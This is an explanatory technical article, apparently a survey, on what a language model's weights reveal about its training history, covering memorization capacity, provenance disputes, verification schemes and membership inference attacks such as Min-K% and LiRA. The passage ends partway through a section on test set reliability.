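# Reconstructing and verifying a model's training history from its weights

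## What is a training history, and who would check it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters, which are set by training. A company that publishes or sells a trained network often provides little more than a file of these weights. The network's training history is everything that produced them: their initial values, the training data and its order, the algorithm and its settings, the hardware, and any earlier model whose weights served as the starting point. The file need not record any of this.

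Researchers in computer security and privacy study what an outsider can infer about a model's training from its weights, or from its answers alone. Other researchers, many of them with regulation in mind, design procedures that would let a developer prove to an inspector how it trained a model.

### How training sets the weights

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.69 when that probability is one half and about 4.6 when it is one in a hundred.

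Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, describe the standard procedure. The developer first fills the weights with random values (the initialization), usually from a bell curve or a uniform distribution centred on zero. A generator computes these values from a single number, the seed, so anyone with the seed and the code can produce them again. Then comes a loop. Each step takes a small random batch of training examples, computes the average loss on the batch, and computes the gradient of that loss: for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if the weight grew slightly. The step ends by moving every weight against its gradient:

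new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient on the batch

Stochastic gradient descent updates each weight by subtracting its gradient multiplied by the learning rate, a small number that the developer picks. At a learning rate of 0.01, a weight of 0.800 whose gradient is 0.5 becomes 0.795. Developers of large models generally use refinements of this method, such as the Adam algorithm, which adjust the size of the updates but keep the same loop of computing gradients and updating weights.

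When the learning rate is constant throughout a run, the final weights equal the initial weights minus the learning rate times the sum of all the gradients. The file contains only the final weights, and a great many different sets of gradients could produce them, so arithmetic alone can't recover the history. But each gradient depends on particular examples and on the weights at that step, and a run on other examples would almost certainly have produced different final weights. It is therefore reasonable to expect the weights to contain traces of their training history, though it is hard to say in advance what those traces will be.

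### Pretraining, fine-tuning and adapters

Developers train a language model in phases, each starting from the weights produced by the previous one. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes the usual order as pretraining on a massive, varied body of text, followed by post-training on a narrower set that is often orders of magnitude smaller. "Midtraining" is a looser term for anything in between. Further training of an existing model on a smaller set is also called fine-tuning.

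The training history of one file of weights can include branches that rejoin and attempts that the developer threw away. The Olmo 3 models are a well-documented example, because the Allen Institute for AI published the data, the code, the logs and the intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report that pretraining the model with 32 billion weights on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 9.5 days on 512 processors and another 35 days on 1,024, including restarts after crashes. For midtraining, the team ran two parallel branches of 100 billion tokens each and merged the resulting weights. A stage on long documents followed, then about nine days of post-training: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. The team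 ran these post-training stages several times with different settings. Training took about 56 days in total and cost about $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour.

Few developers publish this much. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes language models, used six open-weight base models from four developers. The three from the OLMo and Apertus projects came with known training data and checkpoints after each stage of post-training. With models like these, a researcher can compare an inferred training history with the true one.

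Fine-tuning can change every weight or only a few. Full fine-tuning has the drawback that the change to the weights contains as many numbers as the model itself. To avoid this, *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduces low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices B and A, so that the model computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is a small number. For a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, which holds about 151 million numbers, B and A together hold 24,576 at rank 1. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, the saved file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes at rank 4.

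A developer can ship B and A as a separate adapter, or add BA to the original weights and ship the sum, which looks like any other full set of weights. Only someone who also has the original weights can subtract them and find that the difference has rank at most r, up to rounding.

### What there is to know, and who asks

Different people want different parts of a history:

- Starting values and seed: in a dispute over who owns a model, the party that ran the training can produce them, and a thief normally cannot.
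- Training data: a copyright holder wants to know whether her works are in it, and a safety auditor wants to know which dangerous abilities to look for.
- Order of the data: an inspector needs it to re-run a stretch of the training.
- Algorithm and settings: a treaty might limit, say, the share of training steps that use reinforcement learning, and a treaty inspector would have to check.
- Hardware and amount of computation: a regulator may want a report on every run above a certain size.
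- Parent model: a licensor wants to know whether someone has built on its weights outside the licence, and a buyer who pays for an original model wants an original model.

Some of these interests have already led to lawsuits. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, cite Getty Images v. Stability AI and New York Times v. OpenAI, where the plaintiffs allege that developers trained on their material without permission.

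The licensor's question came up in March 2026, when Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, released a model called Composer 2 without disclosing that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Accounts of the discovery differ. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), Kimi employees examined the model; eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) credits users who spotted references to Kimi. Cursor then confirmed the link and said Kimi K2.5 accounted for about a quarter of the total computation. Moonshot called the use an authorized commercial partnership in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026).

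The treaty inspector is still hypothetical. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) compares the role to nuclear safeguards. The same types of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and states accepted inspections to tell the two apart. Likewise, harmful and useful models can be trained on the same chips and differ in the code and data used, so an inspector who only counted chips would miss the difference. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) gives a similar reason for safety auditors to check the training data. A developer can hide a model's abilities from an auditor who only questions it, but an auditor who knows that the training data included, for example, texts on writing cyber-exploits can better target the examination.

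### With the developer's records, and without them

A South Korean dispute in January 2026 involved both kinds of evidence. The company Upstage was taking part in a government project to build an independent model, which had to be trained from scratch. The head of another start-up claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. His evidence, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, was a 96.8% similarity in parts of the LayerNorm weights, which rescale values inside the network. He needed only the two models' published files to find it. Upstage responded a day later with records that only it had. Digital Today reports that the company's chief executive showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government.

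He also argued that LayerNorm weights look alike in unrelated models and make up only about 0.0004% of this one. The first point is a good one, and *solar vs glm*, an analysis posted on GitHub, likewise concludes that LayerNorm weights alone cannot show whether one model was derived from another. But he also concluded that the other 99.9996% is completely different from other models, which does not follow, because the small share shows only how little the accuser had compared.

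The accuser in this case was attempting forensic reconstruction, and Upstage offered material for cooperative verification.

| | Cooperative verification | Forensic reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| What the analyst has | A training transcript from the developer: data, settings, checkpoints | The weights, or only the model's outputs |
| Who holds the rest | The developer, who decides what to hand over | The developer, who may have deleted it |
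| Who may lie | The developer, with a false transcript | The developer, by altering the model or denying the facts; the accuser, by choosing the comparison that suits the charge |
| What a mistake costs | A forbidden model passes, or an honest developer fails inspection | Someone wrongly accuses a developer, or a real infringement goes unproved |

In the cooperative problem, as Choi and colleagues define it, a prover claims that training on certain data produced certain weights, and a verifier checks the claim. The verifier must, with high probability, accept a true transcript and reject a false one, even though hardware noise keeps two runs from ending at identical weights. Choi and colleagues assume that the prover will lie only if it expects to go undetected. A government that checked transcripts by re-running the entire training would have to spend as much on computation as all its developers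 combined. Choi and colleagues therefore build on Jia and colleagues' proof-of-learning, in which the verifier re-runs only selected stretches. This saves computation, but a check that uses little computation will almost certainly miss a transcript that is false about only a few examples. The verifier in Choi and colleagues' scheme also sees the developer's data and weights and has to keep them secret.

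In the forensic setting, the analyst has no commitments from anyone to rely on, so the case depends entirely on the quality of the inference. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagine an auditor who tells a court that a model's training data included a sensitive record. The developer responds by running the auditor's test on similar records that were never in the data, and the test frequently flags those too. Rezaei and Liu conclude that such tests can identify a group of similar records that the model has memorized, but can't reliably identify which exact record was used in training.

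### Reconstructing, detecting, authenticating

Suppose an analyst is investigating which novels a model was trained on. In reconstruction, the analyst has no candidate and must identify the novels, for instance by getting the model to output passages from them. In detection, the analyst has a particular novel and must determine whether it was in the training data. In authentication, the developer claims to have trained on a specific set of ten thousand books and nothing else, and the analyst must confirm or refute that claim. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) draws a similar distinction between uncovering details of a model's data, which it calls assessment, and checking a claim about that data, which it calls verification.

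Success at one task doesn't imply success at the others. If a model outputs long passages of a novel, that is strong evidence that the text was in its training data. A detector can correctly report that a text was in the data without recovering any of it. Neither result confirms that a list of the training data is complete. The hard part of verifying the developer's claim is showing that the model was trained on nothing else. Shavit's approach is to account for what the chips were doing, so that proving which training runs took place helps rule out a forbidden one.

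### How to score a test

Suppose an analyst has a test that scores texts, and a higher score means a text is more likely to have been in the training data. She tries it on eight texts, already knowing which were in the data. The four that were score 9, 7, 5 and 3, and the four that were not score 6, 4, 2 and 1.

She has to choose a threshold. If she flags every score of 5 or higher, she catches three of the four members, a true positive rate of 75%, and wrongly flags one of the four non-members, a false positive rate of 25%. At a threshold of 7, the rates are 50% and 0%. The ROC curve plots the two rates at every threshold, and the area under it, the AUC, summarizes the test in one number. The AUC is also the chance that a random member outscores a random non-member. Here that happens in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

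A ninth text, which may or may not have been in the training data, scores 7. Its p-value is the chance of a score at least that high if the text was not in the data. All four non-members scored lower, but the lowest p-value she can claim is 1 in 5, because the new text is counted with them, making five. To claim 1 in 1,000, she would need 999 non-members that all score lower and that resemble the new text in everything but membership.

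A p-value is not the probability that the developer is innocent. If 100 out of 10,000 texts were in the training data, a test with a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 50 texts that were in the data and 99 that weren't, so about two thirds of the accusations are false.

A membership test can also have respectable average accuracy and still be useless for accusing anyone. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) examined the simplest test, which flags examples with low loss as members, on a network that classifies small photographs. It was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members. Among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where the test should be surest, it was right only 48% of the time, and at a false positive rate of 0.1% it caught no members at all. It was better at recognizing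 non-members by their high loss. Conversely, a test that identifies one member in a thousand with certainty and guesses about the rest has an AUC barely above 0.5, yet it would be far more dangerous to privacy. Carlini and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the false positive rate that matters in court is how often the test would flag the text if the developer had trained the accused model without it. Measuring that rate directly means retraining the model many times without the text, which no outsider can do with a large commercial model. They describe a method that avoids retraining, for publishers who plan ahead. A news site adds a random nine-digit number to each article before posting it. Later it computes the model's loss on the real number and on all the other possible numbers,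 a billion in total. If the model never trained on the real number, that number is no more likely than any other to have a low loss, so the chance that it falls among the 1,000 lowest losses is at most one in a million. The publisher doesn't need to know what else is in the training data, but it must have drawn the number at random before the developer collected the article.

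## How much about its training data can a model's weights hold?

The size of a file of weights limits how much anyone can learn from it. A file of b bits can take 2^b different forms, so an analyst can use it to distinguish at most 2^b training histories. A model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes. No analysis can get more than 128 billion bits of information about the training data from that file.

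Information theory gives a version of this limit for averages. The entropy H(X) of a random quantity X is the average number of bits that the best possible code needs to record its value. The mutual information between a dataset X and the trained weights W is H(X) − H(X | W), where H(X | W) is the entropy that X still has for someone who holds the weights. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(W) − H(W | X), and the subtracted term can't be negative when W is a file of finite size. Hence:

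I(X; W) ≤ H(W) ≤ number of bits in the file

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) prove that if the training examples are independent draws from the same source, the bits that the weights hold about each example, beyond what they hold about the source in general, add up to at most H(W).

The amount of training data a model's weights can hold is limited by their total number of bits, not by the number of parameters. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, prove that a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) can memorize the labels of N well-separated inputs with only about √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors. A million labels would then take on the order of a thousand parameters. But each parameter in their construction needs about √N bits of precision, so the total is still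 about N bits. N yes-or-no labels can form 2^N patterns, and distinguishing them all takes N bits. A developer who stores each weight in 16 bits therefore can't use this construction to save parameters.

### Measuring capacity with random strings

Ordinary training doesn't use every bit of the weights file to store information about the data. A model may give a training text a high probability because it stored that text or because it learned the language well enough to predict it, so it is hard to measure how much the model stored. For example, a model that correctly answers "What is 2^100?" may have seen the 31-digit answer in training, or it may be able to calculate it.

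Morris and colleagues first removed the second possibility by training on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, each drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Since log₂ 2,048 is 11, a string carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The strings have no pattern to learn, so a model that has never seen a string can't, on average, encode it in fewer than 704 bits.

After training, they computed the probability p that the model gave to each string. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can use the model to encode the string in about −log₂ p bits. The number of memorized bits is the saving, 704 − (−log₂ p). For example, if the model gives each correct token a probability of one half, the string takes 64 bits to encode and the model has memorized the other 640.

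They then added up the savings over the whole dataset and repeated the experiment with increasingly large datasets. Models with enough capacity memorized the small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total levelled off, at about 25 million bits for a model with 6.86 million parameters. Across models of roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, each trained for a million steps, the plateau was near 3.6 bits per parameter. This is a lower bound on what the networks could hold, since gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most. Doubling the precision from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

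For real text, Morris and colleagues approximate general knowledge of the language with a reference model, a second language model trained on much more text. Unintended memorization is how many fewer bits the trained model needs to encode a text than the reference model does. If the reference model needs 200 bits for a sentence and the trained model needs 150, the unintended memorization is 50 bits. If the trained model needs 210, it is zero. A weakness of this definition is that the result depends on the choice of reference model, but an analyst can compute it from the finished model and the text without re-running any training.

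As the text datasets grew, unintended memorization rose to the model's capacity and then fell. The models began to predict unseen text better at about the same point. Morris and colleagues suggest that once a model can no longer store texts one by one, it has to share information between them, and that this leads to generalization.

### Why other measurements differ

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, arrived at 2 bits per parameter by counting facts. They invented people with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers, and trained models on short biographies of them. The attributes are random, so their information content is known, at about 47.6 bits per person excluding the name. The measurement includes only the tokens that carry these facts. The model also uses capacity to learn the sentences around them, which probably explains part of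 the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter.

Capacity also depends on the length of training. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when it presented each fact 100 times. Rounding the finished weights to 8 bits barely reduced capacity, while rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. If a developer publishes only a 4-bit version of a model, those weights may therefore hold much less information about the training data than the original weights.

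Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, find 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their six largest datasets, counting every parameter. They also report that the number of facts a transformer can memorize grows exponentially with its width, the length of the vectors it computes with, which seems to contradict the findings above. For their largest dataset, 49,920 random facts worth about 700,000 bits, they needed only 4,617 parameters outside the embedding table, which holds one vector for each word in the vocabulary. That would be about 152 bits per parameter, far more than a 32-bit number can hold. The rest of the information is in the embedding table, which has a row for each of the 16,640 entities and makes up 99% of the network.

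The lowest of the recent figures is 0.785 bits per parameter, which Song and Ye (2026) report in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* for small two-layer transformers that learned random labels. The low figure is more likely due to tuning than to counting only the labels and not the inputs, since Basareh and colleagues also count only the answers. Basareh and colleagues searched for the best training settings at each dataset size and allowed up to 40,000 passes over the data, while Song and Ye used one training protocol. The two networks also distribute their parameters very differently.

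LoRA adapters, the small add-on matrices from the previous section, hold somewhat less per parameter than full models. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-string experiment on a model with 2.2 million parameters. Full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues found at the same precision. Adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter, depending on their rank and on which matrices they modified. Adapters on the network's feed-forward layers stored 1.5 times as much as adapters of the same size on its attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter for a model with 7 billion weights could hold at least 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes of incompressible data, so sharing only an adapter can still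 reveal a good deal of the fine-tuning set.

Two to four bits per parameter is therefore a fair range for well-trained language models, though nobody has measured it directly on the largest ones. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, applies the same reasoning in reverse, estimating the undisclosed size of a model from how many obscure facts it recalls. Storing a founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits, and a model can't work out the year by reasoning, so recalling more such facts requires more parameters. Li calibrated the relation on 93 models of known size. The 90% prediction interval runs from about a third of the estimate to three times it.

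### A small average and large exceptions

Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter its capacity is:

8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits

28.8 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token

That is about one bit for every 520 tokens, or about an eighth of a bit for a 64-token passage. Even if training could use all 16 bits of every weight, the average would stay below a hundredth of a bit per token. The share left for individual texts is smaller still, because the same weights have to hold everything the model has learned about language and the world.

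But the limit applies only to the total, which training doesn't divide evenly among texts. The same 28.8 billion bits could hold about 41 million of the random 64-token strings in full, or 2.6 billion tokens, which is less than 0.02% of the size of the training data. So a model could have no usable trace of nearly all its training texts and still hold millions of passages word for word.

Some texts take up more of a model's capacity than others, partly because they are repeated in the training data. Tan and colleagues hid random eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits of information, in the fine-tuning data of a small language model and trained an adapter on it for three passes. The adapter stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once in the data, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of one that appeared sixteen times. When they used reinforcement learning instead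 of example answers, the adapter stored none of the numbers, because the model never produced the right eight digits by chance and so never earned a reward for them. Different phases of training can therefore leave very different amounts of information about their data in the weights.

Unusual texts also take up more of a model's capacity. Morris and colleagues trained a 20-million-parameter model on more English web text than it could memorize, after removing all duplicates. The texts with the rarest words were generally the most memorized. Seventeen of the twenty most memorized texts contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, which had ended up in the English data. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token.

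How much a model stores about a text also depends on the rest of the training data. When seven of every eight training tokens came from junk text, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored one twentieth as much about facts they had seen 100 times as they did without the junk. Putting a special marker in front of the useful texts, similar to a web address identifying a Wikipedia page, reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold. An analyst who knows how often a text appeared still can't work out how much of it the weights contain without knowing something about the rest of the data.

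### Is memorization necessary?

Theory suggests that a model would be less accurate if it held nothing about individual examples. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, starts from the observation that real datasets have a long tail, with a few common kinds of example and a great many rare ones. A collection of animal photographs might contain thousands of dogs and a single picture of an obscure beetle. During training, there is no way to tell whether that picture is an outlier or the only sample of a kind that will come up again. A model that ignores all such pictures will fail on the rare kinds that do come up, and together these may make up a substantial part of the test.

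Feldman defines a learning algorithm as having memorized an example's label if the trained model predicts that label but would be unlikely to do so had the example been left out. He shows that with long-tailed data, a learner may need to memorize labels in this sense to come close to the best possible accuracy.

In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) extend the argument from labels, which are only a few bits each, to whole examples. They construct prediction problems in which every sufficiently accurate learner must encode nearly all the information in a large subset of its training examples, including information that turns out to be irrelevant. This can happen when each kind of example has certain fixed features and its other features are random. A learner with only one example of a kind can't distinguish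 the fixed features from the random ones, so it has to keep them all. A second example would show that many of them are random. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) similarly connects the need for memorization to settings where the learner has just one relevant sample.

These theorems hold for any training algorithm and any type of model, but they concern constructed problems. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how far they apply to typical datasets. They also don't imply that a language model holds most of its training data, which the capacity ceiling rules out. A model too small to store its rare examples would be less accurate on them.

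### An upper limit on what one example can reveal

Differential privacy works from the other side and caps the influence of any single example. The definition compares two training runs whose datasets differ in one example. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible weight files,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

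Developers usually achieve this by limiting the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise to every update.

The limit on membership tests follows in one step. Let S be the set of all weight files for which some test reports that the example was in the data. If D contains the example and D′ doesn't, the left-hand probability is the test's true positive rate and the right-hand one is its false positive rate. So for every possible test:

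true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a test with a false positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most 0.27% of members. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the bound at that false positive rate is above 100% and places no limit on the test. At a false positive rate of one in a million, the bound still limits the true positive rate to about 0.3%.

The guarantee covers one example at a time. If a text appears in ten examples, ε grows tenfold for that text (and δ grows too), so ε = 1 becomes ε = 10 and the bound is practically worthless. Differential privacy also conflicts with Feldman's argument, because if removing one example can hardly change what the model predicts, the model can't have memorized that example's label. Differential privacy is also a property of the training algorithm, so a verifier can't tell from a single file of weights whether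 the developer added the noise.

### How many bits each question needs

Answering some questions about a training history takes very little information. Suppose an analyst wants to know which of 2 million models in a public collection is the parent of a suspect model. She compares b bits of the suspect with the same bits of each candidate, and unrelated models agree on each bit only by chance. The expected number of false matches is 2 million × 2^−b. To push it below one in a million, she needs 41 bits, about 21 to single out one model among 2 million and 20 for the error rate. An 8-billion-weight file has room for that many bits hundreds of millions of times over.

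The same arithmetic applies to the publisher in the previous section who adds a random nine-digit number to each article. If a model has stored m bits of such a number, measured by the saving in code length, at most a fraction 2^−m of the possible numbers can be as probable under the model as the real one. The p-value is then at most 2^−m, so 20 stored bits are enough for a p-value below one in a million. The eighth of a bit stored for an average passage in a large training set is far too little.

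In the table below, the figures for the first three questions allow an error of one in a million. The other figures give only the size of the answer.

| Question | Bits | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Was this particular text in the data? | 20 | log₂ of 1 million |
| Which of 2 million models is the parent? | 41 | 21 + 20 |
| Which 32-bit seed did the developer use? | 52 | 32 + 20 |
| In what order did the run use 1 million batches? | 18.5 million | log₂ of the number of possible orders |
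| Which 5 billion of 10 billion candidate documents were in the data? | 10 billion | 1 per document |
| What was the full text of 15 trillion tokens? | At least 15 trillion | Assumes compression to 1 bit per token |

The full training text would need more than 500 times the model's capacity of 28.8 billion bits, so no future method will recover it from the weights alone. The list of documents would fit only if training had devoted a third of that capacity to it. The order of the batches takes few bits to specify if the developer's code generated it from a seed.

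Information about training may be impractical to recover even if the weights have room for it. A random seed, for example, may affect every weight, but the only way to find it may be to repeat the training with one seed after another. Weights can also help to confirm a record that is much too large for them to contain. In proof-of-learning, the verifier re-runs stretches of training and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints.

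## Can one tell whether a given text was in the training data?

By the estimates in the previous section, a large language model stores roughly an eighth of a bit about an average passage of its training data, but confirming one text with an error rate of one in a million takes 20 bits. Membership inference, the task of deciding whether a given example was in the training data, should therefore be hard for ordinary texts and feasible for the few that a model has memorized.

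The question first arose in genetic privacy, before language models, when researchers asked whether they could trace a person's data in a pooled dataset (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*). Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, applied it to classifiers built with commercial services from Google and Amazon. They trained a second model to recognize how a classifier's answers differ between records it trained on and records it didn't. One of their datasets consisted of hospital discharge records, where a person's presence in the data is itself sensitive.

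### The guessing game

Carlini and colleagues define membership inference as a game between a trainer and a guesser:

1. The trainer draws a training set at random from some source of examples and trains a model on it.
2. The trainer flips a coin. On heads, he picks an example from the training set. On tails, he draws a new one from the same source, making sure it isn't in the training set.
3. The guesser receives the example. She can query the model and draw more examples from the source, and then she has to say whether the example was in the training set.

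When members and non-members come from the same source, a guesser who ignores the model will be right half the time. If she does better, she must have learned something from the model. Many published tests of language models drew members and non-members from different sources, which made their results look much better than they were.

### Loss and the least likely tokens

The simplest attack flags texts with low loss. Its main weakness is that loss depends mostly on how predictable a text is. A model can have a low loss on a boilerplate legal notice it never saw and a high loss on an odd poem it trained on. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) describes several corrections. One subtracts a second language model's loss on the same text. Another divides the loss by the text's size after ordinary file compression. A third compares the loss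 with the average loss on slightly altered copies.

Min-K% scores a text by the average log-probability of its k% least likely tokens. The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few tokens to which the model assigns very low probability, and that training on the text would have raised those probabilities. For a ten-token sentence and k = 20, only two tokens count. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.02, the score is (ln 0.01 + ln 0.02) / 2 ≈ −4.3. If they are 0.05 and 0.1, it is about −2.6, which makes it more plausible that the sentence was in the training data.

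A probability of 0.05 can mean different things, however. It is low if the model was nearly certain of another token, but unremarkable if the model was choosing among thirty plausible ones. Min-K%++ therefore replaces each log-probability with

z = (log p(token) − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability under the model's own prediction at that position. Kwak and Kim (2026), in *Gap-K%*, instead subtract the log-probability of the model's top guess, divide by σ, and average the result over neighbouring tokens before picking the lowest k%. Their reason comes from the gradient. When the model predicts a wrong token, training pushes that token's score down in proportion to its probability, so a confident wrong guess is less likely to survive in a text that the model trained on.

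All these scores require the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal. Hallinan and colleagues use only generated text. They give the model the beginning of a document, sample many continuations, and measure how much of the real ending appears in them.

### Comparing models trained with and without the text

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues estimates what the loss on a particular text would be with and without training on it. The attacker trains many reference models of the same design as the target, each on a random half of a pool of data. About half of the reference models will then have trained on the text in question. The attacker fits one bell curve to their losses on the text and another to the losses of the remaining models, and computes

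Λ(x) = p_in(ℓ) / p_out(ℓ)

where ℓ is the target model's loss on the text x, and p_in(ℓ) and p_out(ℓ) are the heights of the two curves at that loss. Suppose the losses average 2.0 for models that trained on the text and 2.4 for models that didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the target's loss is 1.9, it is half a standard deviation below the first average and two and a half below the second. The ratio is e³, or about 20, so this loss is 20 times as likely if the target trained on the text.

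Each text has its own pair of curves, so a predictable text no longer looks like a member just because it is predictable. Using the ratio is also justified by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that a threshold on the likelihood ratio gives the highest possible true positive rate for any given false positive rate. This guarantee requires the likelihood of all the weights, which nobody can compute, so LiRA uses the loss instead. On a classifier of small photographs, LiRA identified ten times as many members as earlier attacks did at low false positive rates.

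*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) notes that attacks using only a model's outputs are nearly as effective as attacks using its weights, because the final loss is the best single predictor of membership. It also finds that LiRA's success closely tracks the ratio of the model's loss on unseen data to its loss on training data. A developer can calculate this ratio without running an attack, but an outsider would need the training set.

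### LiRA on language models

LiRA takes a lot of compute, since each reference model takes about as much to train as the target. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used it to find out whether earlier attacks on language models had failed because the attacks were weak or because the task is hard. They trained over 4,000 models with the GPT-2 architecture, from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on C4, a public collection of web text. The largest models trained on over 20 billion tokens, and the largest pool held 100 million examples.

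In the main experiment, Hayes and colleagues trained each model for one pass over its data, with 20 training tokens per parameter. This ratio came from Chinchilla, a study of how to divide computation between model size and data. They used 128 reference models for each attack.

| Parameters | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
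| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The attack beat guessing at every model size but never reached an AUC of 0.7. Going from 128 to 256 reference models improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so adding more would hardly have helped. Hayes and colleagues had expected similar results at all sizes and can't fully explain the variation. They suggest that small differences between training runs may matter, or that a different rule for choosing the amount of data would give more consistent results.

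The attack scored higher on models trained in less typical ways. Its AUC was 0.744 on a 44-million-parameter model that made two passes over half the data, compared with 0.620 when the model made one pass over all of it. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. With a single pass, a model of that size was most vulnerable when it trained on about a million examples (0.753), and less so with far fewer or far more. Even when the AUC was higher after later passes, the attack sometimes caught fewer members at the lowest false positive rates than it had after earlier ones.

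For many individual texts in the training data, LiRA's chance of detecting them was close to one half, so the result could change with the random seed of the training run. Texts used late in training were easier to detect, and the easiest ones tended to be long.

These conditions probably favour the attacker more than current practice does. The 8-billion-parameter model in the previous section trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter, so it has about a ninetieth as many parameters per training token as the models in this experiment. LiRA would likely do worse on such a model, though the uneven results across model sizes make it risky to extrapolate.

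Fine-tuning data should be easier to detect, because developers often make several passes over a small set. Duan and colleagues note that earlier successes at detection came from models trained for more than ten passes, many of them fine-tuned. A fair test is hard to build even when the data are public. Hallinan and colleagues built one from the data used to fine-tune the Tülu models, and drew the texts that were not used in training from instruction datasets the developers had considered and rejected. Those datasets may differ in style from the chosen ones, so a detector could do well by recognizing the style.

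### What a positive result is worth

In the first section's example, 1% of the texts were in the training data, and the test caught half of them at a false positive rate of 1%. If a weaker test catches only 10% of members at the same false positive rate, a flagged text is a member only about 9% of the time. The general rule is:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

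Here the prior odds of membership are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is 10. Membership would be more likely than not only if the ratio were above 99.

Hayes and colleagues looked at the 1,000 texts that LiRA most confidently labelled as members of a 140-million-parameter model's training data. Of these, 713 were members and 287 were not. Since members made up half of the pool, a score in this top group multiplies the odds of membership by 713 / 287, or about 2.5. For a text with a prior chance of 1%, that would raise the probability of membership only to about 2.4%.

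### Tests that could be passed without the model

Published attacks on language models have often scored much higher. Kwak and Kim report an AUC of 0.75 for Gap-K% on the open model Pythia-12B, using 128-token passages from the WikiMIA test set. The same method and model scored only 0.586 on Wikipedia passages from another test set, MIMIR, and 0.52 on general web pages.

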